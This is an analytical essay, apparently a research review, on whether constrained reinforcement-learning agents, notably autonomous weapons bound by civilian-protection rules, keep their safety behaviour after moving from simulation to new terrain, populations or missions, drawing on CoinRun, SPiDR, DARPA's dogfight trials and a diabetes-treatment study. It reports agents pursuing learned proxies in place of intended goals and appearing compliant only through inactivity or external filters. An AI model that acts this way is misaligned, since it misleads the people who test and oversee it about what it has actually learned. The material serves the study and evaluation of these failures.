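The policy's behavior when it detects no familiar cue may matter even more. One policy might fire unless it detects a sign that someone is a civilian, and another might fire only if it detects a sign that someone is a combatant. If every simulated figure carries exactly one of these signs, the two policies behave identically. In a new region, many people may carry neither, and the first policy would fire on them, violating the Protocol's presumption of civilian status. Developers can train for the second policy by including figures with no clear sign and penalizing attacks on them.

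Targeting also differs from CoinRun because the coin was visible to the agent, while civilian status often is not, as in the ICRC's example of the weapons thief. A policy, like a soldier, has to rely on signs that can mislead, so the difference between a rule and a proxy is partly one of degree. Loading a mortar is a better sign than wearing green because it is itself part of the fighting, so it should mean the same thing in most regions.

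### Objections

One objection is that avoiding civilians is a constraint rather than a goal, so experiments on agents that seek coins and cheese may not apply. The CoinRun results offer some support for this view. When the coin moved, the agents stopped going to the right place but still avoided obstacles.

But hitting an obstacle ended the level, so avoiding obstacles helped the agent whether its goal was the coin or the right-hand wall. Sparing a civilian does not help a weapon hit its targets. The only incentive to do so is the penalty, just as the only incentive to go to the coin was the reward. The agent that followed the wrong bot is also a counterexample of sorts, because it visited wrong spheres even though its training had penalized them. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the behavior look like competent pursuit of a goal, not that the network contain one. The objection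 does hold for Langosco and colleagues' stricter formal definition, which requires goal-directed behavior. A policy that merely mistakes a surrendering soldier for a fighter might not meet that definition, even though the harm to the soldier would be the same.

A better objection is that varied training stops agents from relying on proxies, as randomly placing the coins did. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Results from mazes are less encouraging. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese at random places near one corner, the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. In a similar test by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents given standard training scored poorly however large the area was.

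Developers would surely think to vary uniforms but may not think to vary how simulated civilians walk. That omission could matter because 100,000 varied levels of CoinRun did not help while the coin stayed in one place. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent generalized correctly after it continued learning on the new levels without reward information. Developers could try something similar with recordings from a new region, as long as they froze and retested the policy before using it.

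A runtime filter meant to catch the policy's mistakes can also rely on a proxy if it uses a trained classifier. Shah and colleagues collected examples from image recognition, including a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture and one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph showed a ruler. A classifier trained on simulated civilians could depend on uniforms in the same way. The CoinRun result is somewhat encouraging because the policy and the critic learned different proxies even though they shared part of their network. A filter and a policy might likewise make different mistakes, but developers would have to test for this.

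### Evidence that would separate a rule from a proxy

A high score in ordinary scenarios is weak evidence that the agent learned the rule, because an agent that learned a proxy also scores well there. The useful tests change one feature at a time and compare the behavior expected under each candidate rule, as the permeable wall test did. In this table, the mark is the texture that only the simulator's civilian figures have.

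| Test scene | Intended rule | Uniform proxy | Simulator-mark proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformed soldier who is fighting | May fire | Fires | Fires |
| Uniformed soldier who is surrendering | Holds fire | Fires | Fires |
| Fighter in plain clothes loading a mortar | May fire | Holds fire | Fires |
| Civilian in a camouflage jacket, with the mark | Holds fire | Fires | Holds fire |
| Civilian in ordinary clothes, without the mark | Holds fire | Holds fire | Fires |

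The first scene can't show whether the agent learned the rule or a proxy, and no other scene identifies every proxy. A policy that never fires would pass most of the tests, so testers also have to check that the agent can still attack lawful targets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly ruled out incompetence as the main explanation for their agents' failures by confirming that the agents did well on ordinary levels and reached the proxy on the others.

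Testers can also remove a feature, as Shah and colleagues did when they made the coin invisible. If a policy treats a soldier the same way whether his hands are raised or lowered, it is not using the position of his hands. This works only for features that somebody thought to test, so a policy that passes is less likely to rely on the known proxies but may still rely on unknown ones.

Looking inside the policy could reveal proxies that nobody had thought of. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a policy as a readable decision tree for a small grid with a goal and some lava, both always in the same place. Even before the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the tree showed that the policy had not learned the general task. When they moved either one, the agent got stuck, which by Shah and colleagues' standard is closer to incompetence than to a wrong goal.

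A policy that works from camera images is much harder to interpret. Even the small maze networks in Brown and Young's study had 4.8 million weights. Testers could instead check whether the cost critic's estimate rises when a soldier surrenders. But in CoinRun, the critic assigned value to the wall while the policy ran through it, so a correct estimate from the critic would not guarantee that the policy holds fire.

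Shah and colleagues also suggest training several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a human when they disagree. A weapon without a radio link could hold fire instead. Disagreement would expose a proxy that only some of the models had learned, but requiring all of them to agree might stop the weapon from firing at many lawful targets. If every model had learned to look for a uniform, they would all agree to fire on the surrendering soldier.

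## What simulation-to-reality experiments show about unfamiliar terrain

An agent can learn the right rule and still break it in a new place because its actions have different effects there. A drone that learned in still air to turn away from a hospital may drift over it in a crosswind. Roboticists face this problem whenever they move a policy from a simulator to a physical robot, so some of the evidence comes from real hardware.

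### How a policy exceeds its budget after leaving the simulator

Training doesn't reward a policy for staying well below its limit on constraint violations. If extra risk earns extra reward, the best policy goes right up to that limit, and a small error in the simulator is enough to make it exceed the limit in reality.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. An agent chooses once between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost at every later step. With one choice of numbers, the first action leads there 55 percent of the time in every simulator and the second 50 percent, but in reality the figures are 60 and 55 percent. The cost budget allows 55 percent. Training picks the first action because it earns more reward and just meets the budget in simulation. In reality that action exceeds the budget, while the second would have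 stayed within it. The same thing happens however small the simulator's error is.

They also prove a limit on the damage. The real cost of a policy is at most its simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics, meaning the way one situation leads to the next:

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + [γL/(1 − γ)] × M(π)

C_real is the policy's expected total cost in reality, with later costs discounted by γ, and C_sim is the same total averaged over the simulators used in training. M is the average distance per step between the simulated next state and the real one. L is the most the expected future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit.

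The fraction comes from adding up errors. A simulator error in one step puts the machine in a slightly different state, which changes its future cost by at most L times the size of the error. Such an error can occur at every step, and the discounted sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … equals γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ is 0.99. Suppose L is 1 and a policy has a simulated cost of 20 against a budget of 25. With a mismatch of 0.05 per step, the real cost is at most 24.95, within the budget. With a mismatch of 0.1, the limit rises to 29.9, and the bound no longer rules out a violation.

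M covers only the situations that the policy visits in simulation. If a simulator models the air near cliffs badly, a policy that avoids cliffs still has a small M. Training can therefore make a policy safer by steering it away from places where the simulator is unreliable, provided there is some way to identify those places.

### Domain randomization and SPiDR

Domain randomization is the standard way to prepare a policy for the differences between simulation and reality. Developers train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with randomly drawn values for properties such as mass, friction and motor strength, and hope that the real world resembles one of them. To include a safety rule, they require violations of the rule, averaged over all the versions, to stay within a set limit.

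A policy can do well on average across versions of the simulator but badly in some of them, and every version may share an error in something the developers never thought to vary. Widening the range of variation does not always help. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still broke its limit in the test simulator.

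Their own method, SPiDR, keeps the randomized simulators but adds a cost wherever they disagree. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action, and one simulator carries it out and returns the reward r and the cost c.
2. Several other versions of the simulator each predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. The software calculates v, the variance of those predictions, summed over all the numbers that describe the state.
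4. It adds this disagreement to the cost, so that the new cost is c + κv.

The weight κ sets how pessimistic the training is. An ordinary algorithm for constrained problems then trains the policy on the new cost with the old budget.

Disagreement between simulators stands in for the mismatch between simulation and reality, which nobody can measure without real-world data. When the researchers mapped this disagreement for a pole hinged to a moving cart, it was highest with the pole nearly upright, where a small push decides which way it falls. A glide bomb might show a similar pattern. Simulators with different winds would disagree more about where it lands after a long glide than after a short one, so training would favor releasing it closer to the target. The hope is that the policy learns to leave a margin where the simulator is least reliable.

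### Tests on a car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then ran them on a small remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. They scored each collision by the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more. The Go1 had to follow steering commands without moving any joint into the outer quarter of its range. They ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

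Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the real car and robot, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. SPiDR's policies also did the task better on the car, because the other policies drove so fast that they often overshot the goal. On the robot, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move to hardware, so SPiDR's extra caution did little to reduce performance there. The robot result held with a different learning algorithm.

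A third method, RAMU, trains for robustness in a single simulator without randomization. With RAMU's policies, the robot followed the commands in about 12 percent of trials and fell over in the rest, while it completed every trial with SPiDR's. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might do better if combined with domain randomization.

They also tried the simpler remedy of training with a stricter budget, again on the real car. Cutting the budget to 7.5 and then to zero reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. This result is a reason for a weapon's designer not to rely on a budget of zero civilian hits as a safety margin. A stricter budget requires the same extra caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate.

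Choosing the weight κ still requires some real-world trials. The researchers advise starting with a large value and lowering it on the real machine until the measured cost comes close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, even the first run is safe, but the good balance between safety and performance in the published results comes partly from this tuning. Tuning a weapon this way would mean making it less cautious while counting its violations. Developers could do that on a test range, but the resulting value might not suit the battlefield.

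The experiments test unfamiliar physics more than unfamiliar terrain. The robot learned on a simulated flat floor, and the experiments did not include rubble or slopes. The constraint applied to the robot's joints, whose positions it could measure accurately. Five or ten trials can show that a method usually fails, as they did for domain randomization, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

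Simulated tests covered a wider range of changes. In six tasks, the researchers trained in one set of conditions and tested in another, such as different friction or a longer torso. SPiDR met the constraints in all six, while plain domain randomization did not. In one of these tasks, a version of the race-car task, all the training simulators left out the forces between tire and road. SPiDR still met the constraint, and none of the other methods did. This suggests that caution about known uncertainties can also protect against some unknown ones, though a single task is weak evidence.

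Another simulated test is relevant to weapons that rely on cameras. The policy had to swing up a pole using only small grayscale images, while the training software calculated the disagreement from the simulator's exact data. The policy met its constraint under changed physics. A weapon could also be trained using a simulator's exact data. However, the constraint in this test depended on the pole and cart, which were visible in the images, while a weapon's constraint may depend on facts that a camera image does not show, such as whether a bus is still carrying troops.

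### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that a SPiDR policy stays within its budget in the real world if the added cost is at least as large as the mismatch term in the bound. Their argument that disagreement can play this role relies on several conditions:

- The real world has the same states, actions and cost function as the simulators, and only the dynamics differ.
- The expected future cost changes smoothly with the state, so that L is finite.
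- The real dynamics are close to the average of the randomized simulators.
- The range of possible states is limited, and the simulators' predictions always differ at least a little.
- The weight κ is large enough, and some policy can meet the budget with the extra cost included.

These conditions are reasonable for a robot in a laboratory, but several are hard to meet for a weapon. A bomb that lands a few meters further on may hit a house instead of a field, so L can be very large, and the bound then allows almost no mismatch. It is also hard to show that the simulators are close to reality in a place where nobody has flown the weapon. If no simulator includes the updraft over a particular ridge, all of them may predict the same wrong impact point. The proof accounts for this with a separate error term, which does not shrink as developers add simulators.

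The guarantee also concerns the average cost, so it leaves room for the very bad episodes that average budgets permit.

The most important condition for IHL is the first, that the cost function assigns the same cost to the same state in both environments. A rule against hitting obstacles easily meets this condition because a wall is an obstacle everywhere, but a rule against attacking civilians meets it only if the state includes information about who is a civilian.

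### Training with disturbed actions

SPiDR needs simulators that vary in the right ways. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead disturbed the agent's actions during training. A robot whose movements often differ from its commands has to keep its distance from hazards, and that distance should also help when its mass or its grip on the floor changes.

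Simulated robots were trained in three arenas and then tested with 64 combinations of mass and friction, ranging from half to one and a half times the training values. The table gives the average cost over all combinations, then the cost in the worst one. The noise level is the share of random noise mixed into each action during training.

| Noise level | 1 hazard, budget 5 | 5 hazards, budget 8 | 8 hazards and 8 movable objects, budget 25 |
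|---|---|---|---|
| None | 317 / 805 | 269 / 863 | 89 / 537 |
| 0.12 | 438 / 874 | 179 / 843 | 34 / 90 |
| 0.23 | 0.2 / 2.3 | 22 / 91 | 127 / 286 |
| 0.29 | 0.1 / 3.2 | 18 / 96 | 168 / 859 |

In the simplest arena, the two higher noise levels in the table kept the robot within budget even with the worst combination of mass and friction. In the second arena, they cut the cost by more than 90 percent, but it remained over budget. In the third, a little noise helped, but more made things worse. Zubia and colleagues tested only one batch of agents, so they caution against concluding which noise level is best. The results for the untreated agents are perhaps more useful for weapons, because changing only mass and friction took their average cost to between 3 and 63 times the budget.

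Zubia and colleagues also prove that if the new dynamics differ from the old by a limited amount, there is a degree of robustness in training that guarantees safety afterward. The theorem requires the same available actions, a budget in training no larger than the one in use, and a way to translate new states into familiar ones without losing anything relevant to safety. It doesn't specify how much robustness is needed, and a policy that robust may not exist.

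The full method includes a step that a weapon's developers probably could not use. The robust agent guides a second agent that keeps learning in the new environment, and takes over once the second agent commits a violation. With heavy mass and low friction, the second agent committed almost no violations from the start of its training. A weapon with frozen weights gets no such supervised practice in the place where it will fight.

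### A bound for machines with simplified models

Developers often train on a simplified model of a machine because the full one is slow to simulate. For example, the model may treat a quadrotor drone as tilting instantly to whatever angle the policy requests, when a real drone takes time to tilt and may meanwhile drift toward an obstacle. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety this simplification can cost. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no practice on the full system. They show that

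probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − [L/(1 − α)] × (e₀ + βD)

Here δ is the risk of a violation that the simplified model allowed over the whole mission. The drone starts with an error e₀ between its actual and requested tilt. D is the total change in the requested tilt during the mission, β is the error added by each unit of that change, and α is the fraction of the error left after each step. L now measures how strongly a wrong tilt affects the drone's movement.

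With invented values of δ = 0.01, L = 0.05, e₀ = 0.1, β = 0.2 and D = 2, a controller that removes half the error at each step (α = 0.5) gives a safety probability of at least 94 percent. One that removes only a tenth (α = 0.9) gives at least 74 percent. Terrain affects this guarantee through D, which rises with the amount of maneuvering required. If narrow valleys raise D to 10, the first controller's guarantee drops to 78 percent, even though the policy and the drone are the same.

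On a quadrotor navigation task, Rabiei and colleagues found that safety after the transfer from simulation depended on how quickly and accurately the low-level controller tracked commands. This is useful because engineers can measure a drone's tracking before deploying it. But the proof assumes that the simplified model is exact except for the delay. It also defines safety as staying inside a fixed set of positions and speeds, which could describe an assigned area but not a rule about whom to attack.

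### An intermediate stage between simulator and reality

Another approach is to move from simulation to reality in two stages. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023) trained robots to navigate indoors by camera. After the first simulator, the robots went through a more realistic "lab" stage that put more emphasis on safety. Each robot had one policy for reaching its goal and a backup policy for avoiding obstacles. A learned safety critic estimated the danger, and the backup took over when the estimate passed a threshold.

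The lab stage also produced a statistical guarantee, with lower bounds of 70 to 90 percent on expected performance and safety in places the robot had not seen. Hsu and colleagues then tested the pair of policies in ten real indoor spaces.

These guarantees assume that the new places come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so a sample of offices supports a claim about other offices but not about a bombed apartment block. The shield also remained active in the real rooms, so the results describe the policy and shield together and do not establish that the policy learned to comply. A guarantee of 70 to 90 percent gives some indication of what the mathematics could achieve for a robot that navigates by camera, but it would be far too weak for a rule against attacking civilians.

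### Compliance by inactivity

An agent can also comply in a new place by doing almost nothing. Zubia and colleagues note that a "do nothing" policy is safe in many environments, so they rewarded their agents for covering distance to keep them from learning it.

In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used a simulated racing car on a track with eight concrete barricades. They compared a new method with a baseline trained with the usual automatically adjusted penalty, testing on layouts absent from training. Only 2 percent of the baseline's episodes ended in what they call a catastrophe, a cost of more than four times the budget, compared with 8 percent for the new method. But the baseline's average return was about 0.1, which means its cars made almost no progress along the track. They had barely moved in training either, with a return of 0.7 compared with about 32 for the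 new method.

The baseline figures come from only two training seeds, with 20 test episodes each, and the difference in catastrophes was not statistically significant. Although the baseline stood nearly still, it exceeded the budget in 18 percent of episodes, the same share as the new method.

The law may require a weapon to hold fire in an unfamiliar place if it cannot tell who is there. Testers need to know whether it holds fire because the place is unfamiliar or because it has learned to hold fire everywhere. The racing cars were passive in both settings, so their low catastrophe rate on new layouts does not show whether careful driving transfers. Testers can check for this passivity in a weapon by giving it clearly lawful targets in familiar and unfamiliar terrain and counting how many it engages. Developers who find that a weapon never fires will probably reduce its penalties until it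 does, and they cannot use the passive version's safety record to judge the new one.

Agents that do move do worse. Tetteh and Fleming also tested agents on new roads in a driving simulator, with 100 episodes for each method at medium difficulty. The baseline had catastrophes in 41 percent of episodes, compared with 26 percent for their own method, which uses an image-recognition model to add a danger warning during training. Their method had more catastrophes than the baseline on easier roads (35 percent against 30) and slightly fewer on harder roads (31 percent against 33), but neither difference was statistically significant. They did not compare the same method on old and new roads, so the results do not show how much the change of roads reduced safety.

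In Tetteh and Fleming's first tests, the simulator's default settings silently reused the training roads, so the results did not measure performance on new ones. Every method had catastrophes in about 40 percent of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming found a difference between the methods only after they fixed this.

### The DARPA dogfights

The best-known military example of moving learned policies from simulation to reality is the Air Combat Evolution program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The program began in 2019 and trained software to fly dogfights. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the software taught itself by running "billions" of simulations, with rewards for good behavior and corrections for bad.

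Early agents beat human pilots five times out of five in a simulator. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), they had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep a jet from breaking apart, the rules for practice combat, or the limits of weapons engagement zones. The agents did not learn these rules by winning, and the program added them before the software flew a real aircraft.

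That aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that later flew the Guardrails tests. Agents from four developers first controlled it in December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated adversaries. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the jet flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

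*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the official totals of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the 21 flights came before the dogfights, while Defense News includes the dogfights in the total. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, but they never had to during the dogfights. Officials have not reported any breach of the training rules, and DARPA claims in a video that the jet never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

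This is good evidence that software trained in simulation can fly a real fighter aggressively while following flight rules, but weaker evidence that the compliance was learned and carried over without help. The team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, sometimes rewriting flight-control software within a day. The clean record was therefore achieved by successive versions of the software, which engineers corrected between flights. Breaking Defense also reports that the team encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot and added fail-safes. The public accounts do not separate the effects of these safeguards from those of the learned policies, and an agent trained with a safety filter can look compliant while depending on the filter.

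Officials withheld the results of the dogfights, and the published accounts include no figures for how close the jet came to its limits. A count of near misses would be more informative than the absence of reported breaches.

### From flight rules to the rules of war

Flight rules suit this kind of transfer well. A minimum distance from another aircraft means the same thing over a desert as over a city, and instruments can measure it in both places. According to *AI and Test Pilot Duke It Out in Aerial Dogfight*, James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said the program chose dogfighting partly because its rules and measures of success are well understood.

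The flights also removed most of what makes targeting difficult. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received its data directly from the opposing aircraft instead of interpreting its own sensors. There was no jamming, the opponent cooperated with the test, and the missions were all air-to-air. The agent did not have to decide whether the other aircraft was a lawful target, and no civilians were present. Search describes a planned Air Force program, VENOM, that would feed agents data from operational sensors. That would test perception in flight, but it would test legal judgment only if the tests also included people or aircraft that the agent must not attack.

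Kohler reports that the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said every lesson from the program "applies to every task you could give to an autonomous system". This is plausible for engineering lessons, such as how to check new software and load it safely onto a jet. It is not true of the compliance record, because a jet can keep its distance from every other aircraft and still attack the wrong one.

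The pickup-truck example shows why methods aimed at physics do not solve this. Suppose developers randomize wind, mass and friction, but a truck has a 2 percent chance of carrying a civilian in every version of the simulator. Because the versions do not differ in who is likely to be in the truck, SPiDR adds almost no penalty for firing at it. The weapon may handle the new region's winds well and still hit the same six civilians in 20 encounters.

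Developers could instead randomize the chance itself. With equal numbers of simulators at 2, 10 and 30 percent, the average is 14 percent, and firing is worth 10 − 110 × 0.14 = −5.4 points, so the agent learns to hold fire. However, as with a higher penalty, it also holds fire in the original region. The result also depends on the developers guessing a wide enough range. With simulators at 1, 3 and 5 percent, firing is worth 6.7 points, and the agent fires on the trucks wherever it is sent.

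## What happens when the people and the missions change

A weapon can also encounter a population or receive a mission that differs from those in its training, even when its policy handles the terrain and weather well. The closest evidence on new people comes from medicine, where researchers trained agents on one simulated patient and then had them treat others.

### One patient in training, nine in the test

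Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator of diabetes treatment. Every five minutes, the agent observes 14 numbers, including the patient's glucose reading, its trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses and the time until the next planned meal. It then recommends an insulin dose, some food, both or neither. Insulin acts with a delay, so doses given too close together can later push glucose dangerously low. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb food, and the agent cannot observe either.

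The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). In training, the algorithms received a penalty for leaving that range, larger for low glucose than for high, and had to keep the total penalty within a limit. Kwon and colleagues compared eight such algorithms. Each produced separate policies for three age groups and for type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. The researchers trained each policy on a single virtual patient for 5 million steps, then tested it, with no further learning, on nine other patients of the same age group and diabetes type.

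| Algorithm | Time in safe range, training patient | Time in safe range, new patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

PPO-Lag is PPO with the automatically adjusted penalty described earlier, and the others solve the same kind of constrained problem in different ways. PCPO never learned to treat its own training patient, so its performance had little room to fall on new ones. The other seven all met the researchers' safety standard on the training patient, with more than 80 percent of the time in range and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index. On new patients, none of the seven met either criterion on average.

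The algorithms that did best on the training patient also tended to do best on new patients, though the differences were small. The training results were therefore a rough guide to choosing an algorithm, but they greatly overstated its safety.

The difference in episode length probably explains little of the drop. The policies trained on episodes of one simulated day and were tested on episodes of seven, but the results for the training patient also come from seven-day episodes. Length could still matter if errors build up faster in unfamiliar patients.

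The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Kwon and colleagues did not train policies on the test patients for comparison, so some of those patients may be harder to treat. The paper's figures also differ slightly between tables. Averaging its separate results for the three forms of treatment gives PPO-Lag about 79 percent on new patients instead of 75, and a drop of 5 to 12 points across the seven algorithms.

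Training on one patient is also an extreme case. A weapon's developers would presumably simulate more than one population, and the study did not test how much training on more varied patients would have helped. However, the new patients matched the training patient in age group and type of diabetes, so the change was in some ways mild.

### Two filters for the new patients

Kwon and colleagues then added runtime filters to the frozen policies. The first filter takes the insulin doses the policy is most likely to choose, pairs each with every possible amount of food, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. If the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too close to 180, the filter makes that action less likely. If glucose is already below 60, it calls for food and no insulin, without using a forecast. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the decision to the policy, because small errors in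 the readings made the filter overreact in that range.

The second filter uses fixed rules modeled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It requires food when glucose is below 70, withholds insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and requires an insulin dose when glucose is above 250, unless the patient already has at least 2 units of active insulin. The table shows what each filter did for new type 1 patients treated by PPO-Lag.

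| Filter | Time in safe range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The fixed rules prevented most of the lows but caused many highs. Withholding insulin let glucose climb, the dose then needed to correct it could be too large, and the resulting low had to be treated with more food. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they made glucose swing up and down. The fixed rules raised the risk index for nearly every algorithm and form of treatment.

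The predictive filter helped most with type 2 patients who had a pump, where it raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 14.2 points and CPO's by 13.5. Without a pump, PPO-Lag gained only 4.5 points, and its patients' glucose became more variable. The filter did little for PCPO because the filter can only adjust the probabilities of actions the policy proposes. Even when simulated patients ignored half of the recommendations, the filter still helped, and PPO-Lag gained an average of 5 points.

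### The information behind the predictive filter

The filter had more information about patients than the policy did. The policy had learned from one patient, while the filter's forecasting model had learned from 15 days of simulated glucose records for each age group. Kwon and colleagues do not say that they kept the test patients out of those records.

The forecasting model also adapts to each patient during use. It contains several basic patterns of how glucose can change and combines them with weights w that fit the patient's own recent data:

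w* = the w that minimizes ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

G holds the changes each basic pattern predicts, y holds the changes that followed, and λ here keeps the weights from getting too large. This calculation does not retrain the network. It reduced the forecast error by only 1 to 10 percent compared with using the same weights for everyone with the same form of diabetes. Most of the model's accuracy therefore came from elsewhere, probably its broader training data and the recent history it receives as input.

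The experiment is good evidence that using information about new people at the moment of decision can restore much of the lost safety. It is weaker evidence for filters themselves, because the policy did not receive the same information. A weapon's filter that relied on the policy's own classifier would not have this extra information.

The filter also comes with a conditional guarantee. Suppose the forecast overestimates glucose by more than ε at any point in the period it covers with probability at most α. If the filter rejects every action whose forecast falls below 70 + ε, then for any action it permits,

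probability that glucose stays at or above 70 ≥ 1 − α

With the threshold at 80, the margin ε is 10 mg/dL. But when the researchers tested the forecasts on each group of patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and it exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. The guarantee may therefore be weak for the patients whose glucose is hardest to predict, even though the filter improved their results on average.

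Forecasting also made the test runs for the seven competent algorithms 33 to 41 times longer on ordinary processors, using software that had not been optimized. This may be acceptable when the next decision is five minutes away, but there might be only seconds to decide when a missile is approaching its target.

### A new mission under the same rule

The patients changed in the diabetes study but the task stayed the same, whereas a weapon gets new tasks all the time. If a commander moves a target by 50 meters, the flight path barely changes. But if the new position is next to a school, the law might require a different weapon, a different direction of approach or no attack at all.

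Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) that this is a general problem. They contend that the safe way to do a task often changes more sharply from one task to the next than the right way to do it without regard to safety. An agent that has learned a limited set of tasks therefore has more trouble working out how to do a new one safely, even if it performed all the training tasks perfectly.

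They prove a version of this for simple systems that follow

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets how heavily the agent loses reward for each kind of deviation from zero. For every Q, control theory provides a best controller that ignores safety, K_unsafe(Q), and one that does best under the worst disturbances, K_safe(Q). The proof compares their Lipschitz constants, which measure how much a controller can change for a given change in the task:

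Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ over all pairs of tasks

Under certain conditions, Slutzky and colleagues show that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ a³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

R sets the penalty for taking action, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the matrices are aligned. In a one-dimensional system where a, B and R are all 1, the factor in front of Lip(K_unsafe) is 1/(6‖A‖). If A is 0.05, meaning that 5 percent of a deviation remains after one step without control, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. If A is 0.2, the factor is 0.83, and the theorem does not establish that the safe controller is more sensitive.

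The theorem is therefore strongest for systems that settle quickly on their own. It also requires the matrices to be symmetric and to commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But in numerical tests on random systems, the safe controller was consistently the more sensitive one, even when the system did not meet these conditions.

### The quadcopter and the office agent

Slutzky and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks. In one experiment, a network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter from a fixed starting point to a target by copying a teacher. One teacher ignored safety, a second avoided forbidden cubes in the air, and a third was prepared for the worst pushes from an outside force of limited strength. In another experiment, a small language model, LLaMA-3.2, learned to handle customer records by copying GPT-5.2. Its safe teacher followed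 rules such as notifying the user before saving personal information.

The table shows how far the agents' actions were from those of their teachers.

| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepared for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
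| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On the training tasks, the agents copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well. On new targets, the agent whose teacher avoided the forbidden cubes had almost six times the error of the one whose teacher ignored safety, even though the rule and the cubes' positions had not changed. The office agent's error barely changed on new tasks when its teacher was unsafe, but rose by more than half when its teacher was safe.

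The main reason for caution in applying this to weapons is that the agents learned by imitating teachers, not by trial and error, and received no penalty for entering a forbidden cube. An agent trained with penalties could find its own safe routes and might learn to keep a wider margin than the teacher did. The errors also measure the distance between actions, not the number of violations, so a drone could differ from its teacher and still avoid every cube, or stay close to the teacher's path and clip the corner of one.

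The theorem depends less on imitation, because it compares the best possible controllers, regardless of how an agent learns them. An agent trained with penalties would still need to learn safe behavior that changes sharply with the task. But the theorem covers only resistance to disturbances in linear systems, not forbidden areas or protected people. Slutzky and colleagues also rely on earlier research to link a high Lipschitz constant to poor generalization, so the proof does not directly show that safety will fail on new tasks.

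They cite the diabetes study as evidence that safe behavior often fails to transfer even when competence does. But in that study, keeping glucose in range was both the task and the safety requirement, so the results cannot separate safety from competence. The quadcopter results are better evidence for the distinction.

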